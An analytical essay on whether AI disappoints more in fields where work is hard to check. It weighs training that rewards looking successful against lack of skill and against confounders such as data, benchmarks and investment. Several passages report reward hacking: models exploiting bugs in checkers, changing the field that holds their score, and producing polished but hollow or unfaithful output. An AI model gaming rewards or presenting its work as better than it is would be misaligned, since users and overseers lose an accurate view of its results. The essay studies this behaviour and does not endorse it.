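# Confounds in comparing how far AI disappoints across fields of work

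## The gap between demonstration and use, and two explanations of it

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and then write text or computer code. People use them in fields such as coding, law, medicine, office work and fiction. A common complaint is that these systems impress in demonstrations but disappoint when people rely on the results. Some critics add that the disappointment is greater in fields where the work is hard to check. If they are right, there are at least two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. Training may have taught the systems to produce work that looks right, or the systems may lack the skill to do the work.

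A South African case illustrates the complaint. On 10 April 2026 the government published a Cabinet-approved draft national policy on AI for public comment. The draft had 67 references, and at least six of its academic citations were fake, according to Acts Online's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026). Mondaq's *Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy* reports that several of the articles had never appeared in the journals named and that some of the works did not exist. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft sixteen days after publication. In a statement reproduced in Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026), he said the "most plausible explanation" was that the drafters had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

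Apparent success is how good an output looks at first sight to a grader, buyer or user. Real success is how well the output serves its purpose once somebody uses it. The demo-to-deployment gap is apparent success minus real success. The draft looked good enough to get past a department and a Cabinet, but its references, which should let a reader find the sources, failed the first time anyone tried them. An output that is visibly bad, by contrast, has little or no gap, however useless it is.

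The size of the gap depends on what one counts. If all 67 references looked sound and at most 61 were, the gap is at least 9 percentage points. If one counts documents instead, the gap is 100 percentage points, because a text that looked fit to publish had to be removed. Any comparison between fields requires a similar choice of what to count.

Checking these references would have taken very little effort. WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* reports that the Chicago Sun-Times and at least one edition of The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a summer reading list in 2025 on which only five of the 15 titles were real. Those titles would also have been very easy to check. The list's writer told the press that he had used AI and had not double-checked its output, according to Fortune (2025). Verifiability is how quickly, cheaply and reliably someone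 can check an output for correctness. Whether anyone does check is a separate question, which matters as much in training as in a newsroom.

### What each kind of reward pays for

A language model first learns to continue human-written text. Developers then usually put it through reinforcement learning (RL), which makes outputs with high reward more likely. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, describes the procedure as conceptually quite simple, and it is:

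1. The developer gives the model a problem.
2. The model writes an attempt, or several.
3. A program or a judge gives each attempt a number, the reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable and attempts like the low-scoring ones less so.

Then the cycle starts again. In symbols, training adjusts the model $\pi$ to raise the average reward

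$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

where $x$ is a problem from the training set $D$, $y$ is the model's attempt and $r$ is the reward. The formula is the same whatever $r$ happens to be. So the whole dispute about learning to look right is a dispute about step 3.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite for code or an answer key for mathematics. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the scoring scheme from one reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to work through problems at length before answering. An attempt gains 1 point for the correct format and loses 1 for an incorrect one. It gains 2 points if the answer fully matches the correct one, loses 1.5 if it doesn't match, and loses 2 if the answer is missing or unreadable. A correct, well-formatted attempt therefore scores 3, while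 a wrong answer in the correct format scores −0.5. The scheme gives no points for confidence, fluency or a reassuring summary.

An approval reward is based on the judgement of a person, or of a model trained to imitate one. Typically, people rate or compare outputs, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and then scores the attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, contrasts this with a program that checks whether the tests pass, which "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can".

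An approval reward measures apparent success, because the judge scores an output on reading it. Suppose a model has to supply references. If a program looks up each one, an invented article scores zero, however plausible its title. If a judge reads the list without looking anything up, an invented article scores as well as a real one, and may well beat an honest note that no source could be found. The model can then get a higher reward by persuading the judge, without improving the work. The problem arises when judges miss errors. When a judge is competent and takes the time, work that looks good is mostly good, and an approval reward does no harm of this kind.

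Automatic checks, like human judges, are open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward while doing worse on the true objective. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) built checkers with realistic bugs for mathematics, code and the formatted requests models use to operate other software. Automated search and a simple form of RL both exploited the bugs to produce wrong answers that earned high reward. These were controlled settings, not the training of a commercial model. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that learned to write summaries that scored high on word overlap but were of little use to a reader, and others that changed the field holding their score instead of doing the task.

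An exact check can also cover only part of the job. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models had to explain decisions that followed from written rules. A program that checked only the outcome chose the unfaithful explanation over the faithful one 50.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

So verifiable rewards can also teach a model to produce the appearance of success. But they do not reward persuasion itself. To get the reward this way, the model has to find a flaw in the check, and the developer can fix that flaw.

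The same model can be trained with both kinds of reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes a recipe that starts with verifiable rewards and ends with training on examples and preferences, to repair the model's language. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a middle kind, the "semi-verifiable" reward, in which a judge decides whether a response meets each item on a written list of criteria and a formula combines the verdicts. A field can therefore depend on judgement to a greater or lesser degree. It is hard for outsiders to know the degree because, as Toner notes, companies usually release little about how they trained a new product.

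### Verifier's law

The best-known statement of why checking matters is AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei observes that some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do, while others are harder to check than to do. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

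Wei breaks verifiability down into five criteria. There should be an objective truth, meaning that everyone agrees what a good solution is. Checking should be fast, taking a few seconds at most, and scalable, so that many solutions can be checked at once. It should also have low noise, meaning that the result closely tracks the quality of the solution. Finally, the reward should be continuous, so that one can rank many solutions to the same problem by quality.

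Wei discusses code with test cases, competition problems with an answer key, the fact-checking of an essay and a novel diet, though he does not score them one criterion at a time. A reasonable scoring would be this:

| Criterion | Code with a good test suite | Competition mathematics with an answer key | Essay | Dietary advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Mostly, if the specification is clear | Yes | For its facts, not for its merit | Yes, in principle |
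| Fast | Yes | Yes | No: checking the facts can take longer than writing | No: it can take years |
| Scalable | Yes | Yes | Only with more readers | Only with more trials |
| Low noise | As good as the coverage of the tests | Yes for the answer, less so for the reasoning | Poor: readers disagree | Poor: people differ and stray from the diet |
| Continuous | Partly: share of tests passed | No: right or wrong | Roughly, by grades | Yes, once someone has measured the effect |

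The tasks in the table's first two columns rate well because they come with tests or an answer key. Wei points out that reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, and that test cases with ample coverage make the check quick, but somebody has to write those tests first. Without the tests and the answer key, both tasks would be harder to check, and so somewhat more like the essay.

AI does badly at dietary advice even though the question of whether a diet is good for people has a definite answer. Toner makes the same point with chemistry, where a given reaction either will or won't yield a given substance, but somebody must run the experiment to find out. A poem under fixed constraints has no single right answer, but anyone can quickly see whether it meets them. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, asks whether a system can "practice" a task, meaning that it can start over, make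 a great many attempts and get an automatic reward for each (quoted in Willison, 2025). A system can't practice dietary advice this way, because nobody can restart ten years of a person's eating.

As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most benchmarks (standard sets of problems for comparing systems) are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also observes that benchmarks that fail his first four criteria would be unlikely to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because if nearly all the tasks researchers measure are easy to verify, we can infer little from AI's success on them about how it would have done on the others. His proposed mechanism, that fast and accurate checks allow more learning per unit of time, is still plausible. But it explains how AI acquires *skill* and doesn't address whether AI is honest or makes its work look better than it is.

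### Two explanations and one inference

Learned performativity is a tendency, acquired in training, to produce work that looks successful rather than work that is. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, calls something close to it "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that the way hard-to-check tasks are graded causes it. *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit* (2025), by a co-founder of a security start-up, gives an earlier version of the idea. His company wanted models to report only flaws that affected live software, preferably software reachable from the internet. The models kept reporting "potential" problems instead, even when the circumstances were written out for them. He guessed that training had taught them to "sound smart" in conversation, and that pointing out a possible problem sounds smarter than confirming that the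 code is fine.

Capability shortfall is failure because the system lacks the skill or knowledge the task needs. It fits the start-up's trouble about as well as the other explanation does. Telling a real flaw from a harmless oddity requires understanding how a large application fits together, and a model that cannot do this can offer little more than a list of possible flaws. The South African references are also hard to assign to either explanation. Perhaps training had rewarded full reference lists over incomplete ones. Or perhaps the model did not know the literature and wrote what a reference usually looks like, as one would expect from a system that learned to continue text.

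Lack of skill alone can leave a gap between how good a system's work looks and how good it is, if users miss some of the errors. Suppose a system gets 80% of tasks right in each of two fields and has no tendency to impress. In the first field, users spot nine in ten errors at first sight, so 82% of the work looks right and the gap is 2 points. In the second, they spot one in ten, so 98% looks right and the gap is 18 points. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the gaps does not depend on how the system was trained. Performativity could widen the second gap further, and one could not tell from the size of the gap alone how much it had contributed.

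With that in mind, here is the inference that people draw from comparing fields:

1. Approval rewards pay for persuading the judge, and verifiable rewards mostly do not.
2. Developers can use verifiable rewards in coding and mathematics, and have to lean on judgement for essays and advice.
3. So if learned performativity is the cause of the gap, the gap should be wider in fields where the rewards came from judgement.

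The third step needs more support because it assumes that a habit learned in one field largely stays there. Toner reports that some skill in mathematics and code spills over into other work, and that researchers have no principled understanding of when this happens. If habits spill over too, a model that learned to please the readers of its essays might bring the habit to its code. The gap would then widen in both fields, and a comparison could show no difference between them even though performativity was real.

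More often, people see that the gap is wider where work is hard to check and infer that performativity is the cause. This inference works only if the rival explanation predicts a different pattern, and so far it does not. Verifier's law alone would also predict more skill in fields where work is easy to check.

Fields where work is easy to verify also tend to have more training data, benchmarks, investment and expert users. Coding, for instance, is lucrative, and Toner points out that AI companies have plenty of their own expertise in it. Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI systems are especially good at AI research partly because the companies are trying so hard to make them good at it. Each of these four factors could raise real success in coding and mathematics, or help users there catch failures early, regardless of the kind of reward developers had used. A wider gap in essays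 or medical advice might therefore reflect thinner data, fewer benchmarks, less money or users with less expertise, in which case it would not be evidence that approval rewards had taught the systems anything.

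## Whether AI disappoints more where work is hard to check

A direct test of the critics' claim would measure both the apparent and the real success of AI work in several fields. Each large study covers only part of this. The ones that span many occupations rely on graders and end before anyone uses the work. Most of the large studies that follow the work into use are about software, because software projects produce version histories, test results and download counts.

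### Comparisons across occupations and kinds of project

The broadest comparison comes from OpenAI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's deliverable with a professional's, without labels, and ranked the two. Success here means that the expert preferred the AI's version or called it a tie. The best model of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded 47.6% of the time. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

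The results varied a lot between occupations. The strongest models nearly matched the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did badly. It is hard to infer from this whether AI does worse where work is hard to check, because each sector mixes occupations, and a single occupation can include both sums that anyone can recompute and recommendations that take years to prove right or wrong. The models also did worse on longer tasks, so a sector with longer tasks would score worse even if its work were just as easy to check.

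*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 whole freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation and audio production. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The best system passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 projects.

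AI's few successes in 2025 were not confined to work that is easy to check. They included separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, which a listener can judge in seconds, but also logos and advertisements, where quality is partly a matter of taste. AI systems also did well on written reports and on code for interactive charts. The Center for AI Safety mentions transcribing music among the tasks still out of reach in 2026. A transcription is fairly easy to check by playing the score and comparing it with the recording.

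Most of the failures were also easy to see. Mazeika and colleagues found that 17.6% of deliverables had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, and they mention a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A client would quickly notice failures like these, so they add little to the demo-to-deployment gap. A low score on the index is mostly evidence that the systems could not do the job, and much weaker evidence of how often their work looked better than it was.

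The index also lacks the two kinds of work that would be most useful for the comparison. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, the code that runs behind the scenes, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web viewer, although it is well suited to automatic tests. They also left out work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking, which is also noisy to judge.

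Comparing the two benchmarks seems to show the reverse, with AI doing far better on the work that took longer to check. In February 2026 the top scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Experts needed 109 minutes on average to review a GDPval deliverable the first time they graded a task, while the index's evaluators needed about 11 minutes for theirs. But the index's freelance projects had taken people about four times as long to do as the GDPval tasks, and, as Brand and Burnham point out, they mostly call for images, video and 3D models, which AI systems generally handle less well than text. Because of these differences, the comparison is poor evidence on whether AI disappoints more where work is hard to check, and would have been equally poor if the result had gone the other way.

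Surveys of business results use yet another measure of success. AlgeriaTech's *The Measurement Problem That Enterprises Are Finally Confronting* cites a PwC survey of 4,454 executives in 95 countries. Only 12% said that AI had both raised revenue and cut costs, and 56% said they were getting nothing out of it. These answers cover whole companies, so they can't be used to compare a firm's programmers with its lawyers or marketing staff. Splitting the answers by department would help only partly, because a head of software can look up releases and outages, while a head of strategy would often have little more than an impression to report.

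### Disappointment inside coding

AI can disappoint even in coding, where work is relatively easy to check. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' activity changed. Together, autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but raised the number of software releases by only 30%.

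Those two figures are not quite like for like, because agents that work alone cannot publish a release and so count as zero in the 30%. Without them the rise in commits is about 140%, which is still far more than the rise in releases. The gain shrinks at almost every stage between writing code and publishing it:

| Measure | Increase with autocomplete | Further increase with agents that work alongside the developer |
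|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

One might conclude that most AI-written code is no good, but Demirer and colleagues have another explanation. Each stage needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before it, and the people are no faster than they were. A simplified version of their model, with human effort held fixed, is

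$$g_{k+1} = \left[\theta\, g_k^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\theta)\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)},$$

where $g_k$ is output at stage $k$ as a multiple of what it was before AI, $\theta$ is the weight on the previous stage's output, and $\sigma$ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. Their estimates are $\theta \approx 0.75$ and $\sigma \approx 0.25$. If autocomplete multiplies lines of code by 3.28, the formula gives 54% more files, close to the 51% they measured. If AI produced unlimited code, the next stage would still grow by no more than 59%. All of this would happen even if the code were flawless. It is a real disappointment for anyone who expected 180% more software, but it is only weak evidence that the code is worse than it looks.

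Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that people have to take over because AI is bad at them. AI's lack of skill therefore explains part of the shortfall.

The app store results are harder to explain away. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have limited attention for new apps. Demirer and colleagues had no direct measure of quality and say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

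Developers can also be wrong about how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They believed it had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

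This is a large gap between apparent and real success in a field where work is supposed to be easy to check. The developers may have been judging the benefit of the coding tool, which is hard to verify even when the correctness of the code is easy to verify. A test suite shows in seconds whether a function works, but it does not show how long the function would have taken to write without AI, and a developer who has just written it cannot go back and find out.

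The slowdown may well be out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate AI's benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without it. METR thinks it likely that AI speeds developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it cannot say by how much.

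METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much more value they created with AI. According to O'Reilly, their answers came to between 1.4 and 2 times as much. The workers may be right, but the developers in the first trial were also confident, and this survey had no comparison group to check the answers against.

### Failures that people notice and failures that they miss

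Coding also produces an unusual amount of evidence of problems. O'Reilly cites an analysis of 28 million automated runs by CircleCI, a company whose service builds and tests code. Activity was up 59%, but the median team got 7% less code into the main version of its software, and the share of builds that succeeded fell to 70.8%, a five-year low. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from 22,000 developers in which bugs and incidents grew several times faster than output. Computers record most of this automatically, but there is no equivalent record of failures for a marketing plan.

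This makes any tally of complaints misleading. Suppose that AI produces 1,000 pieces of code and 1,000 strategy memos, all of which look good enough to use. The share of failures that anyone goes on to notice is much higher for code:

| Invented case | True failures per 1,000 | Share noticed | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Memos that fail as often as code | 200 | 15% | 30 |
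| Memos that fail twice as often as code | 400 | 15% | 60 |

The recorded failure rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of failures that users notice. When code and memos fail equally often, code appears to fail six times as often. When memos fail twice as often as code, code still appears to fail three times as often. With these shares, memos would have to fail more than six times as often as code to look worse in the records, which is impossible because code already fails a fifth of the time. If users instead noticed half of the failed memos, memos that failed twice as often as code would produce 200 recorded failures against 180 for code, which would hide most of the difference.

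This bias works against the critics' claim, so if careful counts showed more failures in fields where work is hard to check, the true difference would probably be larger. But the claim rests largely on impressions and well-known embarrassments rather than careful counts, and the embarrassments tend to involve the parts of a document that are easy to check. South Africa withdrew its draft policy because a reader could look up its references. Readers had no comparable way to check whether its proposals were wise, and a mistake in those would have been much less likely to force a withdrawal within weeks.

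Developers catch many failures in AI-written code before anyone relies on it, and a build that fails one day and passes the next causes little disappointment. A count of failed builds therefore overstates how often AI code disappoints its users, while a count of complaints about memos understates how often AI memos do.

Expert graders reduce the problem because they inspect every deliverable, whether or not it has caused trouble. But they do not have to act on the work as a user would. A GDPval grader can recompute the figures in an investment report but does not have to invest the money. Brand and Burnham ask whether such graders think like paying customers or partly reward superficial qualities. One sign that they may reward superficial qualities is that Claude Opus 4.1, which came first in 2025, stood out for its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. When Patwardhan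 and colleagues asked other experts about the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of the ratings favored GPT-5's version.

The Remote Labor Index provides some evidence of what superficial inspection misses. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human evaluators' acceptance rate on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while the humans accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom instead of rendering its own 3D model. The 3D model was malformed, but a judge had to open the file to see that. These gaps of roughly ten percentage points arose between two kinds of grader, before any client had tried to use the work.

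Unlike a grader, someone who receives AI work from a colleague has to use it. Hardman's *The Illusion AI Productivity Gains* describes research by Stanford and BetterUp on "workslop", AI-generated material that looks polished but lacks substance. Forty per cent of US workers had received some in the previous month, and each instance took about two to three and a half hours to rework. The sender may honestly count it as time saved. Benchmark tests and medical examinations likewise measure the quality of AI output, but maintainers have to look after AI-written code and patients act on a chatbot's advice.

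Hard checking can also cause disappointment without any difference in the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task whenever the result is not good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H.$$

Here $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ the review time, $w$ the chance that the result is good enough and $H$ the time the expert would need alone. For GPT-5, $w$ was 39%, $H$ averaged 404 minutes and $R$ averaged 109. The model alone was 90 times faster than the expert, but with review and rework it was only 1.12 times faster, at about 360 minutes. If the review took three hours and everything else stayed the same, the total would be about 431 minutes, which is longer than the expert would need alone.

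On this arithmetic, a tool with the same success rate in every field would still disappoint more where checking is slow, at least among users who check. Users who don't check would be pleased with it until something went wrong, and in many of these fields they might never find out. This is a decent reason to expect the pattern even without learned performativity or any difference in skill.

There is little measured evidence that AI disappoints more where work is hard to check. The cross-occupation benchmarks do not sort work by how easily it can be checked, and their results show no consistent pattern. Disappointments in coding are well documented, though some have more to do with human bottlenecks than with bad code. There is too little evidence from other fields to say whether their disappointments are worse. It is reasonable to think that AI probably disappoints more where work is hard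 to check, but the evidence does not support putting a number on the difference.

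## How data, benchmarks, investment and expert users could produce the same pattern

If careful counts showed that AI disappoints more where work is hard to check, the reason might still be training data, benchmarks, investment or expert users, which tend to accompany easy checking. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder if it influences both how easily people can check a field's work and how wide the field's demo-to-deployment gap is, because it can then create a correlation between the two.

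How seriously to take this explanation depends on how much data, benchmarks, investment and expert users differ across fields, and on whether each of them narrows the gap, since benchmarks may well widen it.

### Training data and benchmarks

Outsiders rarely know how much of a model's training data is code and mathematics. One exception is nanochat, a project by Karpathy that trains a simple chatbot for as little as $100. According to Willison, the model first trains on about 24 gigabytes of web text. It then trains on 568,000 examples, of which 8,000 (1.4%) come from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The next stage uses 21,400 examples, of which 8,000 (37%) come from GSM8K. A model this small is a poor guide to commercial ones, but if the share of mathematics can differ this much between two stages of training, a single percentage for a whole model would not mean much.

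The kind of data probably matters more than the amount. The web has plenty of prose, but prose seldom comes with a record of which drafts were wrong and what fixed them, as software often does. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how data vendors buy companies' code repositories, including the bugs and engineers' fixes. An AI developer can give a model the code from before a fix and test whether the model can repair it. To train a model on slide decks, a vendor has to build a copy of PowerPoint and may hire consultants and designers to write a grading rubric. Coding therefore has a data advantage partly because ordinary software work produces both problems and their solutions. Such data should raise real success and so narrow the gap.

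Training data can make a difference even within coding. Willison reports that in October 2025 Karpathy said coding agents were good at boilerplate because their training sets contained many examples of it. He said they were little help with nanochat, whose code he had arranged in an unusual way, and that they kept mistaking it for the more typical code they had learned from. Anyone can run and test both kinds of code, so verifiability does not explain the difference. But the nanochat code was also harder, so lack of data is only one possible cause. By February 2026 Karpathy thought coding agents had basically started to work in December 2025, so the weakness may not have lasted.

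*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) collected 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task by taking one action after another. The researchers sampled 10,288 of the tasks, taking proportionally fewer from the large, repetitive benchmarks, and used a language model to match each one to occupations in a US government catalogue. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with about nine in ten. The tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment.

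Wang and colleagues classed 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital, yet management made up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples and law 0.3%, so a lack of computer work does not explain why these occupations are neglected. They think researchers favoured work with clear instructions and easy checks because it is convenient to test. That is plausible, and Wei would predict it, but Wang and colleagues did not rate occupations by how easy the work is to check. They also counted only benchmarks in which a system acts in a browser, a desktop or a similar setting, which excludes multiple-choice exams for doctors or lawyers. The figures therefore probably overstate the shortage of tests in those professions.

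A benchmark helps developers see whether a change has made their model better, but it also gives them a reason to raise the score in ways that do little for users. At a 2026 event, transcribed in *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy recalled that models used to be famous for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". He thinks developers have since patched this. Yet when he asked leading models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car, their answer was to walk. If developers fix the answers to popular test questions but not the underlying weakness, apparent success will rise faster than real success.

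Developers can also train for a test more directly. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about RL environments, the simulated settings in which models attempt tasks and receive a score. They mention that the company Prime Intellect offers bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. Training on such environments is sensible if the skill carries over to other work. If it carries over only in part, so that apparent success rises by 10 percentage points and real success by 4, the gap widens by 6 points. The effect would be largest in fields with many benchmarks, such as coding and mathematics, so benchmarks could make AI disappoint more there even as good data makes it disappoint less.

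It is also unclear how much the extra benchmarks have improved agents' skill. Wang and colleagues examined how complex a task agents could finish reliably in different kinds of work. Agents did comparatively well at software engineering, but their success fell sharply as tasks became more complex. They could work more independently on design than on software engineering, even though design has fewer benchmarks and is harder to check. But these results pool different agents on different benchmarks, and the design tasks may have been easier.

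### Money and expertise

People interviewed by Barber and Denain said that the first RL environments were for coding and mathematics, and that these are still the most common. Cost is probably part of the reason. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, although an especially complex software task can cost $20,000. A mathematics problem with a known answer needs no simulated software, and a coding task may need only a copy of a repository with some failing tests. To train a model on office work, a developer may first need a working imitation of the office software. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack at around $300,000. But one copy can be used for hundreds of tasks, and $300,000 spread over 300 tasks adds $1,000 to each.

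In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Computing power costs far more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt guessed that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, and argued that this makes compute look like the more important driver of progress. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, replied that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would halt without it. Patel is right that a small share of spending can be essential. But neither of them split the spending by field, so their exchange doesn't show how much more the companies spend on coding than on law or medicine.

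The price of one start-up gives some idea of how much AI companies value coding. Mechanize has about 35 employees and trains AI agents to write software. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, reported that Google was in talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, or over $40 million per employee. In September, Google completed the deal to take on Mechanize's staff, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report citing Business Insider. Google was trying to catch up in coding, so it may have been willing to pay an unusually high price.

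Less easily checked work attracts money too. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. The experts write problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. Mercor's chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply, though he has an interest in saying so. The rates partly reflect what doctors and lawyers can earn elsewhere, but they still suggest that AI companies have not ignored medicine and law.

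Easy checking does not guarantee investment either. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and another said skills learned on them do not transfer as well to other work. The interviewees expected growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports and making spreadsheets. One explained that AI companies look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable. If investors also care about what the work is worth, investment and verifiability cannot be the same thing, which helps anyone trying to separate them.

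Investment should usually narrow the gap, because it makes models more skilled and can also pay for checks that are harder to fool. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of an environment, and one said that it takes "many many iterations" to achieve. Models could therefore be less skilled in a field that gets little investment, and also have more opportunity to learn to fake success there. But if a developer pays designers to reward handsome slides, the money may improve the slides' appearance more than their content.

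Expert users narrow the gap by noticing errors that others would miss. In *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy describes using a coding agent to build an app in which customers sign in with a Google account and buy credits through Stripe. The agent matched payments to accounts by email address, so anyone who used a different address for each would have paid without receiving the credits. Karpathy noticed the mistake, but a user who could not program might have tested the app with a single address, found that it worked, and launched it. When an expert catches such an error, the first version looks less successful, but customers get a version that works better.

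Experts also write the tests used to check AI's work. Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a coding agent to speed up Liquid, the company's template software. After about 120 automated experiments, Liquid read and displayed templates 53% faster. Willison thinks this would not have been possible without Liquid's 974 tests, which showed when a change had broken something. Software can be checked with tests, but programmers have to write them, so it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the field and how much to the people in it.

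### "Verifiable" plus "labs care"

Karpathy thinks AI is so uneven because of "some kind of combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care'" (*Andrej Karpathy*). The labs, meaning the companies that build the leading models, can apply a great deal of reinforcement learning to work that a program can check, but they create more training environments for work that is worth a lot of money. He suspects they have left out many checkable tasks because the skills would not be useful enough.

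In an April 2026 post that Willison quotes, he had given the same two reasons for the progress in coding: tests provide an explicit reward, and business customers value coding, so the largest part of a company's team works on it.

The car-wash question supports the second half of this explanation. Leading models failed it, even though a wrong answer is easy to detect because anyone can see that the car has to be at the car wash. Karpathy also attributes an improvement in chess between two GPT models to additional chess data. Both examples suggest that easy checking is not enough unless someone also works to improve models at the task. They don't show whether that work would be enough without easy checking.

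On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said he finds it hard to name any field, even one where work is hard to check, in which AI has not improved a lot since GPT-4. He attributes this to skills carrying over from one field to another. He does not claim that AI has become as good as professionals in these fields, and he bases his judgement on experience with the models rather than measurement. If he is right, the companies' work on coding and mathematics has also improved AI in the fields they neglected, and AI's real success will differ less between fields than one would expect from the money spent on each.

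Karpathy offers an informed guess, but like verifier's law it concerns only skill and leaves learned performativity aside.

### What causes what

Several chains of cause and effect could connect verifiability to the gap, and some of them bypass it altogether:

- Verifiability → kind of reward → skill → real success.
- Verifiability → kind of reward → learned performativity → work that looks better than it is.
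- Verifiability → benchmarks and investment → skill → real success.
- Commercial value → investment → skill → real success.
- Amount of work done on computers → training data → skill → real success.
- Amount of work done on computers → verifiability.
- Expert users → more errors noticed at first sight → lower apparent success.

The amount of a field's work done on computers is an example of a confounder. Computer work leaves files that a model can learn from, and a program can often check it. A highly digital field could therefore have a narrow gap because of its data and also have work that is easy to check, even if checking had no effect on the gap. Comparing fields with similar data would remove this influence.

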